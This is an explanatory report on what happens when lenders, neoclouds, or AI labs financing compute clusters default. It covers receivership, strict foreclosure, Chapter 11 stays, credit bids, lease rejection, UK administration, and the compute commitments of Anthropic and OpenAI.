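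Private credit funds and specialist AI infrastructure vehicles would take the first losses, followed by the pension plans, endowments and private-equity-owned insurers that back them. Banks would not be the main losers. The non-bank lenders depend little on short-term funding, so they can renegotiate in private. Hepp expects a string of failed refinancings, delayed projects and quiet restructurings more than a single crisis. Control of a cluster could therefore pass to its lenders without a public auction, and outsiders might learn of it months later.

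Part of the scenario has already happened. Schmedders reports that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November. That is 30 to 42 percent of the fall Hepp assumed, though the two groups of companies differ. No large neocloud appears to have defaulted, which fits his view that losses on shares do not turn directly into losses on loans.

Schmedders also relays a November warning from the European Central Bank that AI debt is linking parts of the financial system. If confidence falls, several investments could lose value at once, and investors might stop funding new projects. A cut in one hyperscaler's spending plans might be enough to cause this, even if no big customer defaults.

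He also cites a projection by the research firm Gartner of a $4.9 trillion gap, through 2030, between AI revenue and what data center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Because the gap includes the owners' profit, they could earn nothing and still repay every lender, and the biggest owners have other businesses to draw on. The projection is therefore stronger evidence of disappointed shareholders, and perhaps fewer new projects, than of any particular default.

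### The case that default is further away

In August 2026, before the selloff, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. It cited Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Within nine months, investors had committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the chips and data centers. Much of this financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion a year by May. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

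The study examines whether labs can raise money for new compute, not whether existing borrowers will pay, but the two are connected because a neocloud that can always refinance rarely defaults. Events in the autumn weakened the argument but did not refute it. The Broadcom-backed debt fell only slightly, to about 96 cents on the dollar, and Epoch AI had said from the start that the method works if established companies carry part of the risk. The December loan meets that condition because Meta's contract serves the same purpose as Broadcom's guarantee did for Anthropic.

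Demand for compute is also strong. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive said its capacity was sold out, and its backlog of signed business stood at $104 billion (Gerut 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). By the end of September the backlog was above $132 billion, and quarterly revenue had grown 168 percent in a year, to $3.66 billion. Goldman Sachs upgraded the shares in October, arguing that investors overestimate CoreWeave's future borrowing costs and underestimate what its clusters will earn.

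But CoreWeave has to buy chips and power up data halls before customers owe most of the backlog, and delays can let them exit their contracts. Dina quotes an analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" on the same results. The sold-out capacity matters more for what would happen after a default, because a new operator could easily find users for the chips if demand held up.

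Pimco is fairly optimistic about bonds on data centers that hyperscalers lease. On November 10, the investment-grade ones yielded 1.46 percentage points more than the tenants' own bonds, down from nearly 1.8 points in late September, according to 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026). The firm expects the gap to keep shrinking because permits and costs are slowing construction, so fewer new bonds will come to market. Pimco still owns a lot of this debt and gains if others agree.

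Pimco expects hyperscalers to cut or postpone part of their spending. That would support the price of a finished campus with a paying tenant, but it would leave CoreWeave and other neoclouds with fewer large contracts to borrow against. They would find it harder to raise a loan like DDTL 5.0, which relies on a customer without an investment-grade rating, than one that relies on Meta.

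## Work out who takes over when the owner fails

A neocloud that misses a loan payment usually keeps running its cluster for weeks or months, because its lenders rarely want to own it. A private credit fund has no engineers to maintain the servers, and the customer pays only while they work. Ownership changes when the lenders decide the borrower can't recover, or when the borrower files for bankruptcy and a court approves a new owner.

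### Before anyone files for bankruptcy

Lenders usually start by giving the borrower more time. They can waive a breach, promise not to act on it for a few months, or extend the loan's maturity. In exchange they may ask for higher interest, new equity from the parent, or a restructuring officer they trust to watch the spending. The neocloud still owns the chips, and the lab using the cluster might not notice any change, but the neocloud may need the lenders' permission to sign a new customer.

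If the borrower stops cooperating, lenders can ask a court for a receiver, who takes charge of the property, collects the rent and answers to the court. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects lenders to do this with data centers, according to a March 2026 memo described in Hoffman (2026), *Quinn Emanuel issues warning over data-center financing*. The firm's model is Jericho Plaza, a New York office property whose owner defaulted on a $149 million mortgage. A federal court appointed a receiver in February 2024, and the lender moved toward foreclosure.

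Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, makes money from such disputes. An office property is fairly easy for a receiver to run, but a data center receiver would need a specialist operator from the first day. A receiver for the building would also have no authority over a tenant's chips.

### Taking the shares instead of the chips

A lender with a lien on the SPV's shares, like CoreWeave's lenders under DDTL 5.0, can take over the whole company. *Strict Foreclosure in Private Credit Restructuring* (Hillman, Greenberg and Osaben, 2025) describes a fast way to do this. The lender proposes in writing to cancel some or all of the debt in return for the collateral. If it offers to cancel all of it, the borrower has 20 days to object and is treated as consenting if it doesn't. Other creditors with liens on the shares also have 20 days to object. The process involves no court hearing or public notice and can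 be finished in weeks.

A lender that takes the shares keeps the SPV's customer and landlord unless a contract has a change-of-control clause, but it also inherits the SPV's other debts. Taking the shares works well for an SPV with one loan and one customer, because it has few other debts.

The parent guarantees most of CoreWeave's deal loans, and a lender that cancels the whole debt gives up that guarantee too. To take the shares and still pursue the parent for a shortfall, the lender needs the borrower's explicit consent, and the parent can block the deal by objecting. The borrower's owners often want something in return, and Hillman and colleagues report that many deals leave them with 2 to 5 percent of the new company.

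A lender that can't get consent can hold a sale of the shares under state law and bid at it. The law firm Haynes Boone estimates that this kind of foreclosure takes 10 to 60 days, compared with more than a year to foreclose on a mortgage through the New York courts. This is why some building lenders want a lien on the SPV's shares as well as a mortgage.

After a takeover, the lenders typically hold shares in the new owner in proportion to their loans, so a committee of funds could end up owning the cluster. The engineers generally work for the neocloud's parent, so the committee might pay the parent to keep running the same servers.

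### What a Chapter 11 filing stops

A borrower can interrupt a foreclosure by filing for Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts or sells itself. The filing triggers the automatic stay, which halts seizure and collection, and managers normally stay in charge. HouseCanary, a real estate analytics company, filed in New Jersey to stop a foreclosure auction that it said threatened to destroy the company, according to Law360's *Real Estate Tech Co. Files Ch. 11 To Stave Off Foreclosure*.

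The stay generally protects only the companies that file. If CoreWeave's parent filed and a deal subsidiary did not, the subsidiary's lenders could still enforce their claims on its chips and cash. The stay would cover the subsidiary's shares if the parent owned them directly, but not if they belonged to a holding company that had not filed. Hillman and colleagues advise lenders to include such a holding company in the structure from the start.

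Waiting is expensive for a chip lender because the collateral loses value quickly. Two years into the loan on the illustrative campus, the neocloud owes the fund $2.69 billion. If the equipment loses 35 percent of its value a year, it is worth $2.37 billion then and about $1.91 billion six months later. Bankruptcy law (Title 11 of the U.S. Code) lets the court compensate a lender for such a decline with cash payments or extra liens, which lawyers call adequate protection. Covering the decline in cash here would cost the neocloud nearly $80 million a month.

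The neocloud could afford that if the hyperscaler were still paying, because the contract brings in about $133 million a month after rent, power and staff. Without a paying customer, it couldn't, and the court would have good reason to lift the stay or push for a quick sale.

A lender whose collateral is worth more than its loan has a weaker complaint, because the court may treat the surplus as enough protection. If the equipment loses only 25 percent of its value a year, the fund's collateral is initially worth $0.46 billion more than its loan. Depreciation and unpaid interest would use up that surplus in about five months.

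The fund also has a lien on the customer's payments. Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, the neocloud can't spend that cash unless the fund agrees or the court allows it, so the fund often gets to negotiate the neocloud's budget.

### New loans to a bankrupt company

A bankrupt neocloud still has to pay wages and electricity bills, and customers' payments may not cover them. If it needs to borrow, the court can let a new lender rank ahead of existing ones, as long as the existing lenders have adequate protection. Existing lenders often make the loan themselves so that nobody gets ahead of them, and they usually set deadlines for a sale. Whoever makes the loan can therefore influence when the auction takes place, and may also bid in it.

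Pine Gate Renewables, a US solar developer that filed for Chapter 11 in November 2025, shows how a failed owner's projects can be sold when they are financed separately. According to pv magazine, some of its lenders agreed to finance the bankruptcy case. Each would make the opening bid, known as a stalking horse bid, for the projects that secured its own loan. Rival bids were due in about 45 days, and Pine Gate's finished projects kept generating power.

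CoreWeave's seven deal loans also have separate collateral. If the subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy along with the parent, a sale could split the company by loan, with a different group of lenders making the opening bid for each block of chips.

### Which contracts the new owner gets

Section 365 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company, with court approval, keep the contracts it wants and reject the others. To keep a contract, the company must fix most past defaults and show that it can meet its future obligations. It can then transfer the contract to a buyer, usually even if the contract forbids transfers.

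The other party generally can't cancel a contract just because the company filed for bankruptcy, even if the contract allows it. The hyperscaler on the illustrative campus couldn't use the neocloud's filing to escape a contract it regretted. It could still object to a failure to perform, such as late delivery, but it would probably need the court's permission to cancel.

Some contracts can't be transferred without the other party's consent, notably nonexclusive patent and copyright licenses. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* treats GPU compute agreements as contracts that a debtor can keep or reject. But the software that comes with the chips may depend on nonexclusive licenses, so a buyer might need the software vendor's consent to run the cluster as before. Federal courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep such a license even for its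 own use.

The neocloud's lease on the data hall has the tightest deadline. The neocloud must keep paying rent, and it has 120 days to decide whether to keep the lease, or 210 if the court grants an extension. The landlord must consent in writing to any further extension. If the neocloud misses the deadline, it has to give back the hall, and the law caps the landlord's claim for the remaining rent. If a chip sale takes more than seven months, the fund's servers could be left in a building that neither it nor the neocloud has the right to use, unless the fund has its own access agreement.

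### The sale and the credit bid

A company in Chapter 11 can sell a cluster under section 363 after notice and a court hearing. The buyer can take it free of old liens if, for example, the lienholders consent or the price exceeds the value of their liens. If the buyer acted in good faith and no court paused the sale, a later appeal can't undo it. Such sales can take as little as 30 to 90 days, according to Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*.

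A secured lender can make a credit bid, which means bidding the debt it is owed instead of cash. Suppose a rival cloud company offers $2 billion in cash for the neocloud's equipment and customer contract. The fund can bid up to its full $2.69 billion claim, even though the equipment is worth less than that. If the fund expects to earn more than $2 billion by hiring an operator, it will outbid the rival. Otherwise it will take the cash. The rival can rule out a winning credit bid only by offering more than $2.69 billion, which would repay the fund in full.

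The fund would still need some cash to pay the overdue amounts on any contracts it wanted to keep and to repay any bankruptcy loan that ranked ahead of its own claim.

Judges can limit a credit bid "for cause", as one did in the bankruptcy of the electric car maker Fisker. In 2013, the investor Hybrid bought the US government's $168 million loan to Fisker for $25 million and planned to use it to acquire the company. The court capped Hybrid's credit bid at the $25 million it had paid, which made room for other bidders. The Chinese parts maker Wanxiang won the auction in February 2014 with a bid of about $149 million.

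The case matters to any company that hopes to buy discounted chip debt and swap it for a cluster. The CoreWeave deal loans quoted in October 2026 were too close to full price to make that attractive. The parent's unsecured notes were much cheaper, but their holders have no lien to bid with.

### Whether the SPV stays separate

Lenders to an SPV count on keeping its chips out of the parent's bankruptcy. This works only if the parent's transfer of the chips to the SPV was a true sale. Courts look at who bears the risk of loss, who controls the assets, whether the buyer can demand money back from the seller, and what the parties intended. If a court decides the transfer was really a loan, the chips belong to the parent's bankruptcy estate, and the automatic stay covers them.

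Some of CoreWeave's loans look more exposed than others to challenges from the parent's creditors. Cape Fear Advisors reports that in the newest deal, the parent sells GPUs to a subsidiary for no more than 70 percent of the project's capital spending. The creditors might argue that this price was too low, but the parent owns the subsidiary, whose shares should be worth more as a result. They have a better argument in the parent's guarantees, which leave the parent with much of the risk. DDTL 4.0 would be easier to defend because its lenders have almost no recourse to the parent.

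A court can also merge the assets and debts of an SPV and its parent, which lawyers call substantive consolidation. The leading test comes from a 2005 appeals court ruling on Owens Corning, a building materials company. Whoever seeks the merger must show either that the companies ignored their separateness so thoroughly before the bankruptcy that creditors treated them as one, or that their affairs are now so tangled that separating them would hurt all creditors. The court refused to merge Owens Corning with its subsidiaries, even though the subsidiaries had guaranteed its bank debt. CoreWeave's separate loan agreements and bank accounts would make a merger hard to justify.

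The Compute Law Blog notes that no court has tested these rules on an AI data center SPV. It also suggests that the SPV's lenders would become unsecured if they lost. That is probably too pessimistic, because a lender with a valid lien would normally keep it on the same chips, whichever company owned them. But the lender could lose the ability to act quickly, and the cluster could become part of a larger sale.

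A simpler risk is that the SPV files for bankruptcy with its parent. General Growth Properties, a US shopping mall owner, did this in 2009 with many SPVs that could still pay their bills. It had replaced some of the independent managers whom lenders expected to guard against such a filing. A New York bankruptcy court refused to dismiss the cases. The lenders kept their liens but couldn't foreclose, and the group could use surplus cash from the malls. An SPV's documents should therefore show who appoints its independent directors and whether the parent can replace them.

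### What the customer keeps

A customer's position after its supplier fails depends heavily on what it rented.

| Contract | If the bankrupt owner rejects it | What the customer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Property lease | The tenant can stay for the rest of the term | Power, cooling and other services |
| Equipment lease | The customer can probably keep chips it already holds | Maintenance and repairs |
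| Cloud service | The customer generally has only a damages claim | The compute itself |

A tenant of real property has the strongest rights. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a tenant can either leave and claim damages or stay for the rest of the lease, including extensions. The deadline for choosing isn't always clear. *Bankruptcy Court Decides Issue of First Impression Concerning Code Section 365(h)* (Lowenthal, 2026) describes a Georgia case in which neither the parties nor the court could find an earlier ruling on the question.

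Staying is worth less to a tenant in a data center than in an office. The landlord no longer has to provide services such as cooling, and the tenant can only deduct the resulting losses from its rent. If cooling failures cost a tenant $300 million and its remaining rent is $200 million, it has to absorb the other $100 million. A hyperscaler with its own engineers could perhaps take over the cooling plant, but a smaller tenant might have to move out.

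The right to stay also applies only once the lease term has started, so it doesn't yet cover the roughly $1.3 trillion of hyperscaler leases that have not begun. If a developer fails before handing over a hall and rejects the lease, the hyperscaler can claim damages but doesn't get the hall.

A sale can also threaten a tenant already in the building. In a 2003 case called Qualitech, a federal appeals court held that a sale free of other parties' interests could end a tenant's right to occupy the property. The law firm Nutter explains that the rule protecting tenants after a lease is rejected didn't apply, because the company had sold the property without first rejecting the lease. Other courts disagree. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Casino Tenants Revel in Victory Enforcing Section 365(h) Rights* describes a ruling for tenants that drew on the bankruptcy of Crumbs, a cupcake chain, where the judge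 reasoned that the specific protection for tenants outweighed the general power to sell. A tenant is therefore safer if it objects before the sale or gets the buyer to take on the lease.

The protection for real property doesn't cover chip leases, but a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Mission Product*, probably helps customers who lease chips. The court held that rejecting a contract breaches it but doesn't undo rights already granted. In the court's example, a law firm that leases a photocopier can keep using and paying for it after the dealer rejects the lease. By the same logic, Anthropic could keep using the TPUs it leases from the Apollo and Blackstone vehicle if the vehicle failed. But the vehicle depends on Anthropic's rent, so it's unlikely to fail while Anthropic is paying.

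A cloud customer never holds the machines, so it can't keep them if the neocloud rejects its contract. It then becomes an unsecured creditor, behind the lender with a lien on the chips. It still owns its data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it may need the operator's help to copy them out.

Advisers quoted by Kulp (2026), in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, expect the assets to survive a neocloud's failure, with a possible sale, a change of control and new prices. The chips will probably keep running, but not necessarily for the same customer. When demand is high, a new owner has a strong incentive to reject a cheap contract and rent the chips to someone else at the current price.

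Greg Clark of the IT company GDT warns that customers can't assume they will find replacement capacity, and suggests running the most important work with two providers, although this is expensive. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, thinks customers that use a neocloud only for training can move more easily, provided there is capacity elsewhere. A lab training a frontier model would have difficulty finding that capacity.

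### CoreWeave's prepaid customers

Customers that pay in advance have more to lose. CoreWeave said in November that customers had prepaid on 70 percent of its 2026 deals, some for the whole contract. Prepayments added $3.5 billion to its operating cash in the first nine months of the year, and it expects to collect roughly another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits this winter.

If CoreWeave or a buyer keeps a prepaid contract, it has to deliver capacity for little or no new cash. Suppose a customer has three years left on a contract worth $1.5 billion at the agreed price, and the owner could rent the same chips to others for $1.2 billion. The owner gains by keeping the contract only if the customer still owes more than $1.2 billion. A customer that has prepaid more than a fifth of the remaining price is therefore at risk of having its contract rejected, while one that pays monthly is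 safe.

A fully prepaid customer in this example would have an unsecured claim of around $1.5 billion. If unsecured creditors recovered 20 cents on the dollar, the customer would get $300 million back and need another $1.2 billion to replace the capacity. US law gives priority to some customer deposits, but only for individuals' household purchases.

Large customers can try to reduce this risk by asking for a letter of credit from a bank, a lien on the chips, or an account that keeps their money separate until CoreWeave delivers. A customer with several contracts may be able to deduct its loss from what it owes on the others. A buyer might also honor a prepaid contract to keep a company like Meta as a customer. CoreWeave hasn't said how much of the $9 billion has such protection.

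The outcome also depends on which company signed the contract. If a subsidiary created for the deal owes the capacity and stays out of bankruptcy, the prepaid contract remains in force even if its parent has already spent the money.

### Core Scientific and Cyxtera

Core Scientific, a US company that mined bitcoin and hosted other miners' machines, filed for Chapter 11 in Texas on December 21, 2022. It had agreed on a plan that would have given its convertible noteholders nearly all of its equity. The noteholders also provided its bankruptcy loan. Early in 2023 it replaced that loan with $70 million from the investment bank B. Riley, which gave it more time. Bitcoin's price then more than doubled. When Core Scientific left bankruptcy in January 2024, its old shareholders kept about 60 percent of the company.

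Parts of the business changed hands. NYDIG, a bitcoin finance company, canceled $38.6 million of debt in exchange for more than 27,000 mining machines, or about $1,400 a machine. Core Scientific rejected its hosting contract with Celsius, a bankrupt crypto lender, in a dispute over power costs, and switched off about 37,000 of Celsius's machines. Celsius later acquired a Texas site from Core Scientific in a settlement worth $45 million, including $14 million in cash.

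The sites that Core Scientific kept became valuable for AI. In June 2024, CoreWeave agreed to rent 200 megawatts, the same capacity as the illustrative campus, from Core Scientific for 12 years. CoreWeave also offered to buy the whole company for about $1 billion, but Core Scientific refused. In July 2025, CoreWeave made an all-share offer worth about $9 billion, which Core Scientific's shareholders voted down that October. The lease gave CoreWeave the use of the power and buildings without ownership.

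Cyxtera ran data centers where customers installed their own servers. It filed for bankruptcy in New Jersey on June 4, 2023. Its lenders provided a $200 million loan and agreed to take over the company if no buyer offered enough, under a plan that would have cut its debt by more than $950 million. In November the asset manager Brookfield agreed to buy the business for $775 million. The sale closed in January 2024, and Brookfield combined Cyxtera with Evoque, another of its data center companies, to form Centersquare. Cyxtera rented many of its buildings, so Brookfield also agreed to pay one landlord, Digital Realty, $275 million for four of them.

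Cyxtera's lenders could have taken over the data center company but chose cash instead. Chip lenders would probably do the same if they got a decent offer. Core Scientific's case is less reassuring for a neocloud that hopes to wait out a slump. Its shareholders gained from the delay because bitcoin recovered, but AI chips lose value as newer ones arrive, so rents would have to rise quickly for a neocloud's shareholders to gain from waiting.

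### If the owner is in the UK

Nscale, a neocloud with a large gap between its plans and its funding, is based in London. Its US projects may belong to US companies that could file for Chapter 11, but a British owner would more likely go into administration. An insolvency professional called an administrator then takes over from the managers, and creditors' claims are stayed. A lender with a lien on substantially all of the company's assets can usually choose the administrator without a court hearing, so it has more influence than a US lender over who runs the cluster at the start.

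In the UK, a lender to a large project may have the even stronger option of appointing an administrative receiver, who runs the company mainly for that lender's benefit. The law mostly abolished such receivers but kept an exception for projects with at least £50 million of debt and step-in rights. Many data center financings could qualify.

Customers of a UK neocloud have more freedom to leave. A 2020 law stops most suppliers from ending a contract because a company has become insolvent, but it doesn't stop customers. If the contract allows it, a hyperscaler could cancel on the day the neocloud entered administration. A UK administrator also has no general power to transfer a contract without the customer's consent, so a buyer that wants the contract must either get that consent or buy the shares of the company that holds it. A lender with a lien on those shares is in a better position than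 one with a lien only on the chips.

When a UK data center owner enters administration, the administrator can stop performing a cloud contract, leaving a customer that wants to stay with an unsecured claim, much as in the US. A tenant that leases a hall normally keeps it when the building changes hands, because a UK administrator can't reject the lease the way a US debtor can.

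## Work out what happens when the customer or AI lab cannot pay

If the AI lab on the illustrative 200-megawatt campus stops paying, the neocloud still owns the chips. The hyperscaler between them must still pay the neocloud under its own contract, so the chip fund and the banks keep getting paid. The hyperscaler gets back the use of about 100,000 chips, which it can use to train its own models or rent to another lab. If the lab had signed directly with the neocloud, the neocloud would lose the income that repays its chip loan, and its lenders might choose the next operator.

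In Chapter 11 the lab could keep some contracts and reject others, just as a bankrupt owner can. How much a supplier can claim for a rejected contract depends on the kind of contract.

### How the contract's form sets the claim

Section 502(b)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code caps what a landlord can claim when a bankrupt tenant rejects a lease of real property. The landlord can claim the rent for one year or for 15 percent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent, plus any rent already overdue. Congress wanted to keep landlords with long leases from crowding out other creditors.

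Suppose a lab rents a data center for $1 billion a year and rejects the lease with 13 years left. Fifteen percent of 13 years is 1.95 years, so the landlord can claim at most $1.95 billion of the $13 billion the lab had promised. The claim reaches the three-year limit when 20 years remain, so the landlord can claim no more with 25 years left than with 20.

Courts disagree about how to measure the 15 percent. Some count the rent due over the next 15 percent of the remaining lease term, which is 1.95 years in this example. Others take 15 percent of the total remaining rent, which lets landlords claim more when the rent rises each year. If the rent in this example rose 3 percent a year, the cap would be about $1.98 billion under the first method and $2.34 billion under the second.

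The landlord still has to prove its loss, and most states expect it to make a reasonable effort to find a new tenant. If a new tenant immediately paid $900 million a year, the landlord would lose $1.3 billion over the 13 years and could claim only that amount. If the new tenant paid $700 million a year, the loss would be $3.9 billion and the cap would cut the claim in half.

That cap does not apply to cloud service contracts or chip leases, because they are not leases of real property. A cloud provider with the same $13 billion contract can claim the full amount, minus what it saves on power and staff and what it earns, or reasonably could earn, from other customers.

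If the lab rejected both contracts, nobody else wanted the capacity, and $3 billion was left for these two unsecured creditors, the landlord would get about $390 million and the cloud provider about $2.6 billion.

The larger claim also gives the cloud provider more votes. A class of creditors accepts a reorganization plan only if more than half of the creditors who vote approve it, and those who approve hold at least two-thirds of the debt held by all who vote. With 87 percent of the debt here, the cloud provider could vote down a plan that sold the lab to a rival. A court can sometimes approve a plan over a class's objection, but generally only if shareholders get nothing until that class is paid in full.

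A judge can also disregard a vote cast in bad faith. In 2011 an appeals court upheld such a ruling against the satellite company DISH, which had bought the debt of another satellite company to gain control of it. A cloud provider voting on a claim from its own contract would have a better defense than DISH did.

After a default, the parties could fight over whether their contract is a lease, as the lab would want, or a service, as the operator would want. Many data center operators rent out space under documents that describe a license or a service, but courts look at the substance, including whether the customer has exclusive possession of a defined space.

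The cap generally protects only the bankrupt tenant. A landlord can usually still pursue a solvent guarantor for everything the guarantee covers, so Google's support for the rent at TeraWulf's sites could be worth far more than a claim against a bankrupt Fluidstack.

### What Anthropic has promised

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) to show $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

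Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the November 2 total comes from agreements that one side can terminate or that depend on unmet conditions. The remaining 76 percent, about $682 billion, is harder to escape. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed value.

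Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimums Anthropic owes the three big cloud companies.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same, and Anthropic can cancel only for a serious breach that Amazon doesn't fix |
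| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or cancel any block of capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |

In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted seven compute contracts worth $630 billion in the October version of the filing, 70 percent of it non-cancellable. In Chapter 11, Anthropic could reject even the non-cancellable contracts, leaving the suppliers with unsecured claims instead of the payments.

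Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver, roughly a seventh of what it owes suppliers over 12 months.

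Even so, Anthropic is far from default. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If all the IPO money went to the company rather than to selling shareholders, it would have about $213 billion.

From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, the commitments would exceed it by about $49 billion a year, and the cash would last more than four years. If revenue halved at once, the cash would last about three years. Wages, other costs and any new commitments would shorten both periods. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that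 the company plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints.

### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI filed for its own IPO confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so most available figures come from reports of what it has told investors. In February 2026 it gave them a compute target of about $600 billion. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported in July that the target was now $750 billion by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cites a July investor presentation that gives $856 billion and projects a cash burn of $278 billion. The two July compute figures may cover different years or costs.

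These are spending plans, so they don't show how much OpenAI has signed for or how much it could cancel. Suppliers' filings, such as CoreWeave's for DDTL 3.0, give some of this information.

OpenAI appears to have less money to fall back on than Anthropic, and its backers became more cautious during 2026. Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent turned into a $30 billion equity stake (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). In August, Nvidia cut a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data center in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, 2026). In October, OpenAI cut its target for a funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). OpenAI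 could still raise money on a scale few companies can match, but it appears to depend more on its next round than Anthropic does.

### What a lab in trouble would do first

A lab short of cash would probably cut its short-term compute first. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute and infrastructure bill. The SpaceX contract, at $3.75 billion a quarter, may account for most of that. Letting such contracts lapse would reduce costs within months, but Anthropic would lose revenue if it was using the capacity to serve paying customers.

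SpaceX could also use the 90-day exit first if it doubted that Anthropic would keep paying. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service.

The lab would then try to cut back on capacity that suppliers haven't delivered. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late, so Anthropic's right to cancel undelivered blocks could be useful. Some of Anthropic's other agreements depend on the supplier raising money or securing a site. If suppliers couldn't get data center financing, Anthropic would owe less, but it would also lose clusters it was counting on.

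These exits wouldn't help much in a sudden cash crisis. The November 2 filing shows $69.8 billion due over 12 months, and only about $4.3 billion of that comes from the agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, so dropping all of them would save about 6 percent. To save more, Anthropic would have to persuade Google, Amazon and its other large suppliers to accept less than they are owed.

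Suppliers might ask for shares instead of the money they are owed. Some already invest in their customers. In April 2026, Amazon committed up to $25 billion of new equity to Anthropic, which agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to the investment site inter.capital. Swapping unpaid bills for shares would let the lab keep its compute, but it wouldn't necessarily give the supplier control, since the shares might not carry votes. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by strategic business partners.

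The lab could also sell itself to a large backer. Anthropic's founders could probably refuse, because their single special share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects them to keep running the company indefinitely. They would lose that protection in bankruptcy, where a plan can cancel every share, including theirs. Founders who expected bankruptcy would therefore have a reason to negotiate a sale first, while a supplier might prefer to wait for the bankruptcy.

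Bankruptcy would probably be the last step, unless a government bought or nationalized the lab first. Before a filing, an unpaid cloud provider can usually suspend service under its contract. Cutting the lab off is harder after a filing, although the lab would have to pay for the compute it used during the case.

If Anthropic rejected all three big cloud contracts, Google would hold about 44 percent of their combined minimum commitments and Amazon about 40 percent. Even if their claims were reduced for capacity they could rent to others, each might have enough votes to block a bankruptcy plan. Both compete with Anthropic and own shares in it, so they might not vote for the plan that repaid the most debt.

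### Why a supplier may accept less

Suppose the lab with 13 years left on its $1 billion lease offers to stay for $700 million a year. If the landlord agrees, it collects $9.1 billion over the term. If it refuses, the lab rejects the lease, and the landlord recovers perhaps 20 percent of its $1.95 billion claim, or $390 million. If the hall then stands empty for a year, the landlord needs a new tenant paying about $726 million a year for the remaining 12 years to match the $9.1 billion. It should take the offer unless it is fairly confident of finding such a tenant.

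If a customer stops paying in a slump, the landlord probably couldn't easily find another. A data center hall fitted out for one customer's racks may also need work before another can move in. The landlord has its own debt, too. A reduced rent of $700 million might still cover the interest, while an empty hall could put the loan into default within months. The landlord's lenders may have to approve the lower rent, because they lent against the original lease.

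A cloud provider can use the capacity itself, so it has less to fear from losing a customer. It is also likely to recover more, because its claim has no cap. But it might still offer a discount to a lab it owns shares in, because a bankruptcy could wipe out that investment too.

When compute is scarce, a supplier may benefit if a customer defaults. Anthropic says that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Part of that premium pays for flexibility, but it also suggests that a supplier with a low-priced long-term contract could rent the same chips to somebody else for more. A lab that defaulted in late 2026 could therefore have quickly lost its clusters to another customer. The lab would have more bargaining power in a slump, when its suppliers had nobody else to rent to.

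### Weights, user data and staff

A lab still owns its weights when a lender seizes the cluster that runs them. The lab's own lenders may have a lien on the weights, but Baker Donelson warns that standard collateral descriptions may not cover model weights and advises lenders to check that their liens do.

A lab's model weights are probably trade secrets, and the lab can lose that legal protection if it stops taking reasonable steps to keep them secret. A failing lab may have laid off some of its security staff, which would weaken its legal claim to the weights and make them easier to steal.

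A bankrupt lab can sell its weights with the court's approval, but some of its partners might be able to keep using them. Under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, a company with a license to intellectual property, including trade secrets, can keep its rights after the bankrupt owner rejects the license, if it keeps paying royalties. The law firm Baker Donelson says a sale of the weights generally can't take those rights away.

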